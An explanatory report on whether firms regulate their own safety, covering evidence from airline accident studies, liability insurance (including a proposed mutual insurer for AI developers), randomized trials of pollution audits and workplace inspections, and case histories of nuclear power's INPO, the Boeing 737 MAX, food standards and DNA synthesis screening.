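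Some of these sales may have happened because small firms with lower costs could keep old wells profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to go on producing. But a large firm can also sell a nearly exhausted well to a buyer that will never be able to pay for sealing it. If only the current owner is liable, even a careful firm can escape liability by selling the well, without preventing the harm. The rule could instead require the buyer to have enough insurance before the sale, or keep the seller responsible if the buyer can't pay.

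### Airlines with falling profits

Airlines have a large commercial stake in safety, since passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. But safety also costs money every day, and an unprofitable airline may delay maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examines whether the finances of 35 large American passenger airlines affected their accident rates from 1957 to 1986.

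She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking losses caused by an accident for its cause. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this was a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

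Rose compared each airline with itself in other years to test whether profits and safety were linked only because good managers are better at both making money and avoiding accidents. The link became stronger in this comparison. It appeared mainly at smaller airlines and was absent or unclear at the largest. She suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely.

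The results for less serious incidents were similar. Among the smaller airlines, a margin one percentage point higher went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Among the largest airlines, however, higher profits went with more reported incidents. The more profitable ones were not necessarily more dangerous, because an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of what goes wrong.

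Rose's study is not a natural experiment, because no outside event changed the airlines' profits at random. A route that became harder to fly, for example, might have reduced both profits and safety. A sudden rise in fuel prices would be a better test, especially if it hurt some airlines more than others for reasons unrelated to their safety.

If lower profits do cause accidents, they could do so in two ways. One is that an airline near bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash, so its stake in safety shrinks. The other is that its stake is unchanged but it can't afford maintenance. Rose couldn't distinguish between them. If the problem is cash, raising the penalty for an accident could fail or even make things worse, since a firm that expects to run out of money this year can't spend much to avoid a lawsuit it might face next year.

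Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Brigham Young University, he found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Accidents were most likely close to the goal, where a small saving could determine whether the airline met it. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously cut safety spending to meet a target.

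This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that accidents were more common when profits were low. But Rose used the profit margin itself, while Madsen compared results with the airline's target, and a profitable airline can narrowly miss an ambitious target. Neither study shows that a commercial stake in safety is useless, but even a firm that would lose a great deal from an accident may take less care when it is short of money or under pressure to meet a financial goal.

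### Insurers as private regulators

In Texas, insurers made drillers bear some of the cost of the harm they did to others. An insurer that has to pay for a firm's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless firms more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make them pay the first part of any claim. It can also pay for safety research or ask legislators for stricter rules.

But insurance also creates moral hazard, where a firm takes less care because someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this loss of care. Texas drillers probably took little care before they were insured, since the smallest ones would never have paid for a serious accident anyway. A rich company with a good safety department already takes more care, so insurance could reduce it further.

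Insurers do this best when they can tell which firms are dangerous and charge them more. Texas had more than 8,000 oil and gas operators, so its insurers could compare firms' records, and they knew from experience roughly what sealing a well would cost. Insurers find it much harder to price a danger that has never produced a claim. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A fair premium would be $10 million, but an insurer that wrongly believes the chance is 0.5 percent will offer to cover it for $5 million and win the business. That insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time its more careful competitors will seem to have overcharged.

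An insurer also has no reason to care about harm it won't have to pay for. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, the insurer saves no more when the company prevents a $50 billion catastrophe than when it prevents a $1 billion accident. If victims can't prove who harmed them, neither the company nor its insurer pays. Insurance can therefore make up for a company's lack of money, but not for a law that leaves most of the harm uncompensated.

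Trout proposes a single specialized insurer for the few largest AI developers, preferably a mutual, meaning one owned by the companies it covers. It would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude and leave routine claims to other insurers. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless a law requires developers to buy this coverage. The law would also have to rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single developer, because a developer insured by its own subsidiary would still be risking only its own money, and no outsider would have a reason to check its work.

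A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to compete for customers. It would also gain more from safety research. In the earlier example, none of five developers would fund a $50 million project alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $100 million in claims. The members of a mutual would have another reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

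Trout also favors a liability rule that doesn't require victims to prove negligence, or one that makes a single company responsible for the harm. Either rule would give the insurer more reason to prevent the harm instead of preparing to argue in court about who was at fault.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), citing insurance against hacking. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already criticized the broader idea of insurers as regulators. Trout summarizes the critics' examples, in which insurers failed to make their customers more careful or to cooperate with each other, and charged too little to gain market share. Some encouraged customers to avoid liability by completing safety checklists or hiding information, which made no one safer.

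Cyber insurance is a worrying precedent because hacking has much in common with the misuse of AI. Hackers change their methods when defenses improve, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. An insurer can ask whether a company uses a security tool but may struggle to find out whether the company uses it well. An AI insurer would face the same difficulties with far fewer customers to learn from, and with models that may change several times during a one-year policy.

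A mutual would avoid some of these problems because it would have no need to undercut competitors and its members would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer does. But the developers would own the insurer that was supposed to be strict with them, and if they all underestimated the same risk, the premium would be too low for everyone. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt the mutual and its members together, again leaving the victims unpaid.

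The Texas results are good evidence that compulsory financial backing can work when the harm is familiar, the firms are numerous and their records are available to insurers. None of these conditions holds for an AI catastrophe. An insurer could still require precautions, such as independent tests or tighter control over who can copy a model, without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. Its value would then depend more on how well its inspectors judged safety than on how it priced its policies.

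## Randomized trials of inspection and auditing

An independent test makes a firm safer only if the tester reports what they find and someone acts on it. Economists have studied both steps in randomized trials.

### What random assignment adds

In a natural experiment, researchers have to argue that the firms they compare were otherwise alike. A lottery makes that argument unnecessary. If chance picks 100 of 200 plants for inspection, the two groups will on average be alike in the age of their machines, the care their managers take, and even traits nobody measured. If the inspected plants then have far fewer injuries, the inspections are almost certainly the reason.

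Inspections are hard to study without randomization because inspectors often visit plants that have just had an accident. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that this can mislead researchers in both directions. Inspected plants tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful even though the inspectors didn't cause the injuries. Injuries also usually fall after a bad year, whether or not an inspector comes, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. If a plant that normally has four injuries a year has ten, is inspected and then goes back to four, a researcher comparing the years before and after would credit the inspector with a 60 percent reduction.

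Voluntary programs have a similar problem. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the program's methods, and supposes that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms may join. Their injury rates fell from average to low after they adopted the methods, so even comparing each member with its own past would make a useless program look effective.

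### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator can take away an auditor's license for false reports, and no plant may keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row.

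These safeguards didn't work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the fee depended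 on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half got about $1,050.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. This gives an estimate of how often auditors in each group falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limits:

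| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne dust, auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

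Without the reforms, most of the gap between the auditors' pollution readings and the colleges' must have come from false reporting by auditors. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off afterward, which would have led even an honest auditor to report less pollution than the colleges found. But plants under the reformed system also knew the date, and the gap there was much smaller.

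Pollution also fell at plants under the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants, excluding plants that were also in a parallel trial of more frequent inspections. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall reduction is also uncertain, because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

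Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest audit put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under a tenth of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 50 percent over the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

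Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefits went to people who lived with the pollution, so this was not an aligned measure. The plants seem to have cut pollution because honest reports made penalties more likely.

### Which parts of the reform deserve credit

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the reformed system got every part. Duflo and colleagues had only 473 plants, too few to test each part separately.

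There is weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus, which started only in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The other plants showed no similar jump. The bonus is the most likely reason, but anything else that changed for the reformed group at the same time could also have caused the jump.

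Re-checking may also have helped by itself. When the colleges began to repeat readings at plants under the old system, auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked started to report more accurately at those plants, although nothing else about their work had changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked just by attracting more honest auditors. It's also unlikely that auditors became honest simply because they had more money, since that would have improved their reports under both systems.

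Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the new fee was only about $420 higher, so an auditor could still have gained by inventing the numbers. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

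Results might be worse over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Under each system, only about 70 percent of plants submitted an audit. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants chose not to submit one under the old system.

### Workplace inspections in California

Cleaner production in Gujarat mostly benefited people outside the companies, but preventing injuries at work can also benefit the employer. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study that Levine described to Congress, compared 409 of these firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions. All 818 firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

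Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The average claim therefore cost about 18 percent less. Inspections may have prevented serious injuries more than minor ones, or the comparison group may have had a few very expensive claims by chance.

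The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so its recorded injuries can rise even as its real injuries fall. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, very large manufacturers' reported injury rates more than doubled.

Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. About 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had disappeared by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates for growth were also close to zero:

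| Effect of an inspection on | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they selected similar firms for comparison. The Department of Labor's reviewers therefore classified the study as nonexperimental, despite its title, and rated its evidence as moderate. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms drawn, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The reviewers still considered the study well conducted because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

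### Whether the firms had overlooked a saving

Firms that save money after a compulsory inspection could apparently have saved it earlier without one. The Porter hypothesis is the same claim about pollution, and the California study appears to be good evidence that the claim holds for workplace safety.

The estimated saving depends on generous assumptions. Injury claims cost these firms $25,253 a year on average, so a 26 percent fall is worth about $6,600. Levine adds $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims, and arrives at $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. That ratio comes from an insurer's survey of executives, 56 percent of whom put their indirect costs in that range. If claims had fallen only as much as injuries did, by 9.4 percent, the same method would give $36,000 to $71,000. The figures also include insurers' savings, which an employer gets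 only if its premium falls.

The firms may also have spent more on safety than they saved. Levine and colleagues didn't measure what firms spent on new equipment or how much time managers gave to safety. Suppose a firm in the study saves $20,000 a year, about the low end of Levine's range. If its managers and supervisors spend an extra ten hours a week on safety, at $40 an hour, the time costs $20,800 a year, which is more than the firm saves. If the firm saves only the $6,600 in claims, a little over three extra hours a week would cancel the saving.

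A cost of that size wouldn't show up in the other results. By Levine's estimates, the average firm's payroll is about $2.3 million, so even $39,000 a year, the high end of his range, is less than 2 percent of payroll. It would be a smaller share of sales, and the study can't rule out an 8 percent fall in sales. The lack of detectable harm therefore shows that inspections didn't ruin firms, but leaves open whether firms profited from them.

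The improvement lasted five years, which is some evidence that the firms had overlooked a saving, because managers who found the new precautions a waste of money could have dropped them. But a firm is unlikely to remove a machine guard it has already paid for, and it might expect the inspector to return. Levine notes that inspected firms may have improved because they had to correct a violation, learned something from the inspector or started to think about safety. Only the last two explanations fit the idea of an overlooked saving, and the study can't separate them from the first.

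The measures probably benefited society, whether or not the employer gained. Levine puts the total, including wages that injured workers would otherwise have lost, at very roughly $230,000 per inspection over five years. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports Toffel's view that random, mandatory inspections are a worthwhile investment "rather than voluntary compliance programs." The study supports the view that inspections are worthwhile, but it didn't compare them with any voluntary program.

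### A larger test with a true lottery

The same three researchers later studied a federal OSHA program that chose workplaces to inspect by lottery from those with two to four times the average injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The researchers knew which workplaces had not been selected, so they didn't have to construct a comparison group.

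The effect was smaller than in California. Workplaces that OSHA randomly selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, in the inspection year and the three years after. OSHA actually inspected about 80 percent of them, and for those the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 percent of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong. Sales, employment and survival didn't change significantly.

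The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Part of the difference may come from how the two estimates treat the 24 percent of workplaces that were not randomly selected for inspection but were inspected later. A rough correction divides the 3 percent effect by the 56-percentage-point gap in inspection rates, which gives about 5 percent, so this can't explain the whole difference. The 3 percent figure is the more cautious one to rely on because it comes from the preregistered analysis. It could still be too low if inspected workplaces started to record more of their injuries.

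Preventing even 0.8 injuries per inspection is a good return for the government, because an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. But if dangerous workplaces commonly overlooked large savings, inspections should have prevented more injuries than that. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most, so the average may combine some firms that had a lot to learn with many that had little.

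### What supply-chain auditors report

Many large brands send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied such audits without random assignment, so its findings are observational. The researchers' 2021 summary covers nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when members of the team had visited that supplier before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations.

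The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, but it has other possible explanations. A brand may be more willing to pay for an audit when it already suspects a problem, in which case the audits it pays for would find more violations even if every auditor were honest. A team that returns to a factory may report fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones the team found last time. Nobody re-checked these audits, so the researchers couldn't tell which violation counts were right. The study is more useful for its findings about training and experience, which the Gujarat trial didn't test and which matter because even an independent auditor can miss a hazard such as a blocked fire exit.

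### Conditions for a credible audit

The evidence is strongest for simultaneous changes to who picks the auditor, who pays, who re-checks the work and who sees the result. Each change closes a loophole that the others leave open. If plants pick their auditors, auditors known for leniency get more business even when they are paid from a central pool. If an outsider picks the auditor but the plant sets the fee, the fee may not cover the cost of the measurements.

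In every market Duflo and colleagues know of, the audited party hires its own auditor. They include certification under the environmental standard ISO 14001, and this arrangement may help explain why certified plants don't reliably pollute less. They also cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

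Assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of the effort spent learning about the client when that takes months, as with a bank's accounts or an outside audit of an AI company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

The amount of re-checking needed depends on how much an honest report would cost the firm. Suppose an auditor's license is worth $20,000 in future profits, and a false report carries a 20 percent chance of exposure and loss of the license. The auditor's expected loss is then $4,000, so a plant would have to offer a bribe larger than that. A plant facing a $2,000 fine would rather pay the fine, but one facing a $50,000 shutdown would be willing to pay a $10,000 bribe. Even if every report were re-checked, that plant could still offer $25,000, which is more than the license is worth. When the stakes are that high, the auditor needs to have more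 to lose than a license, or several auditors have to examine the same plant.

The last condition depends on who gains from the safety measure. If the measure pays for itself, showing the result to the firm's own managers may be enough, since they can act on it and keep the savings. If it mainly protects outsiders, the result has to reach someone who can make the firm act. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, but even there, plants that expected only a warning letter changed little.

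## Case histories of self-regulating industries

Researchers can't randomly assign industries to regulate themselves, so most of the evidence about whole industries comes from their histories. A history can show how one event led to another, for instance whether a careless company improved when its rivals complained or only when a regulator closed its plant. It can't show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. Writers also tend to choose striking cases, such as nuclear power, whose safety record improved, and Boeing, two of whose aircraft crashed.

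Four questions make the cases easier to compare: who bore the harm, who could tell how safe a company was, who could punish a careless one, and what backstop existed if the industry's own rules failed.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had only minor effects on public health, but it endangered the business of every company that owned a reactor. Joseph Rees reports in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that officials remembered each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself." A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a license to run an American reactor has belonged to it since.

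INPO relies on inspections by people who run reactors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for oil drillers. At the time, a team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing the report. INPO matched industry pay, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

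INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterward, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

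These grades distinguish between plants that have the same public rating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also sorts reactors into five categories and publishes the results. For 2025, it put five reactors in the second category and none in the three below it. Nearly every reactor therefore had the top public rating, which gives its owner little reason to improve.

Executives cared about each other's grades because an accident at one plant would hurt them all, through both public opinion and the law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. In a blog post about INPO, Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly.

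Utilities also pay less to insure sites with good grades. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual they own, and it covers damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost power production. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had ever tried. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but couldn't take copies. According to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the utilities now let it have the full reports.

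This insurance covers only the owner's losses, but it also protects the neighbors because an accident that releases a lot of radiation usually wrecks the reactor first. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of the measures INPO asks for are therefore probably aligned measures.

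But INPO's authority also depended on the regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response still didn't satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission treats this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had power, though the order of events suggests that INPO's disapproval alone hadn't been enough.

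INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly, but this means the public can't check the reports. If it finds a violation that the utility hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC learns of it. It doesn't campaign for nuclear power, because that could make its judgments less credible. The oil spill commission wanted drillers to keep any safety institute similarly separate from their lobbying association, the American Petroleum Institute, but the drillers set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the association.

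The commission also describes two failures in industries without a strict regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed," after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of a housing slump. Electric utilities that opposed rules on toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not impose the rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Two cases can't prove that the lack of a strict regulator caused the failures, but in both the government had given up the power that the NRC used at Peach Bottom.

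### Measuring INPO's effect

American reactors run better than they did in 1979. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and INPO reports that the typical plant now produces more than 93 percent of the power it could. But shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures by 2030 is proving difficult.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and many reactors later passed to owners who lost money whenever the reactors stopped running. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that when a reactor's operating license took 10 percent longer to review, the reactor later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events, which suggests that the regulator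 deserves some of the credit. Review times weren't random, so this link may have other causes too. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

The absence of another meltdown isn't strong evidence either. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If the yearly chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor, the country would have had a 64 percent chance of avoiding one. If the yearly chance were twice as high, the country would still have had a 41 percent chance of avoiding one.

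The industry also came close to a serious accident. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a barrier against the release of radiation. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, calls the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American reactor since Three Mile Island and notes that the NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection that would have found it. One of INPO's main jobs is to spread warnings of such problems, but the task force report *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concludes that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry all failed to follow up earlier ones.

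Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reports a proposal to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) yearly inspection hours by 40 percent, and its inspection hours for emergency preparedness by 56 percent. The five commissioners had not yet voted on it. An NRC official defended the cuts, saying inspectors rarely find much in these areas because the utilities manage them well. That may be true, but utilities may also manage them well because they expect to be inspected. One NRC employee said inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

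The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified reduced inspections partly by citing the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." But INPO can't count on new companies joining. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a plant, so they may eventually push the startups to join. Until then, the government would be relying more on INPO just as its voluntary membership stopped being universal.

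### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer also has a lot to lose from an accident. The oil spill commission listed aviation with nuclear power as industries where firms police themselves because each one's reputation depends on the others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself, under FAA supervision.

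In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and decided to put larger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push it down without the pilots doing anything. The software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor led MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft repeatedly until they crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

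Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Simulator training takes pilots off their routes and costs airlines money. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation, Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how presenting the flight-control software MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and proposed describing it as part of an existing system.

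Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. The officials, who set the training requirements, therefore left MCAS out of their report, and it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training materials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

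A rough calculation shows why a huge financial stake in safety may not have been enough. By early 2019 airlines had ordered about 5,000 of the 737 MAX. If Boeing had owed every buyer the same $1 million per aircraft, simulator training would have cost it $5 billion. The crashes cost it about $20 billion directly. Even a manager who foresaw that bill would have expected to save money by avoiding the training, unless he thought that doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by at least 25 percentage points. Avoiding it could be a bad decision even if nobody at Boeing thought the aircraft was that dangerous. Better software was cheap by comparison, and Boeing eventually made MCAS compare two sensors. But explaining the problem to the FAA beforehand would have put the promise about training at risk.

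The airlines were large, expert customers, usually the best enforcers of a private standard, but they pushed for a weaker one because they wanted to save on training and didn't know about the danger. Some Boeing employees could see more than the airlines could. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. But they worked for Boeing, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

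The FAA, the regulator in the background, failed too. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It didn't ground the MAX until several days after the second crash, when most other countries had done so.

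The grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors cost it $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Then in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, and prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The two sides settled in 2025 for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. A judge dismissed the criminal case that November, although he doubted the settlement held Boeing accountable.

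By then the FAA had begun to trust Boeing again. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its new aircraft. The FAA had issued those for the MAX itself since 2019. In October it raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42. Boeing entered 2026 with part of its delegated authority restored, but under closer inspection than before the crashes.

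### Supermarkets and their food suppliers

Unsafe food harms the people who buy it, who usually can't see the danger. Supermarkets have more power than shoppers because they can refuse a supplier's whole crop. Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990 gave them a reason to use that power by making a shop responsible for selling unsafe food unless it could show that it had taken reasonable care. British supermarkets began to inspect their suppliers, and in the late 1990s they and other European chains drew up common standards so that a farm or factory wouldn't have to satisfy each chain separately.

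Maurer writes in The Regulatory Review that private European food standards have changed how farmers grow food from Africa to Australia. This is good evidence that large buyers can enforce a standard in places where their own governments have no authority. It is weaker evidence that the standards make food safer, because farms can use the required methods and keep the required records without reducing illness.

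A standard can also fail when buyers don't properly check that suppliers meet it. In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America gave hundreds of people salmonella, and nine died. A private auditor hired by the company had rated its Georgia plant "superior," and some food manufacturers relied on such audits. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants years earlier, found them unsanitary and refused to buy from them. This contrast is consistent with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly when the plants no longer chose and paid them, though Nestlé's inspectors may just have been better.

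Buyers can also enforce standards that protect outsiders, if their own customers care enough. Maurer credits private initiatives with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths from tuna fishing, even though those deaths don't harm the people who eat tuna. American law also restricted imports of tuna from fleets that killed dolphins, so buyers don't deserve all the credit. In timber, Maurer writes, environmental groups and the industry each set up a standard, and the two became more alike as they competed for support. This helps the public if the weaker standard improves, but competition can also weaken the stricter one.

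Shops face lawsuits and lost sales when food they sell makes people sick, and investigators can often trace an outbreak to a factory. Shops' power as buyers would do much less to make food safer if nobody could connect an illness to the food that caused it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly make part of a dangerous virus for someone who plans to release it. Careful providers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening mostly protects people who have no dealings with the provider, so the provider gains little from it. Screening may protect the provider's reputation, but customers mainly notice the price and the delay.

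Screening also becomes a larger share of the cost of an order as DNA gets cheaper, because a specialist still has to review suspicious orders. If screening costs an average of $5 per order, it adds 5 percent to a $100 order but 20 percent to a $25 order, and a competitor who doesn't screen can leave that $5 out of its price.

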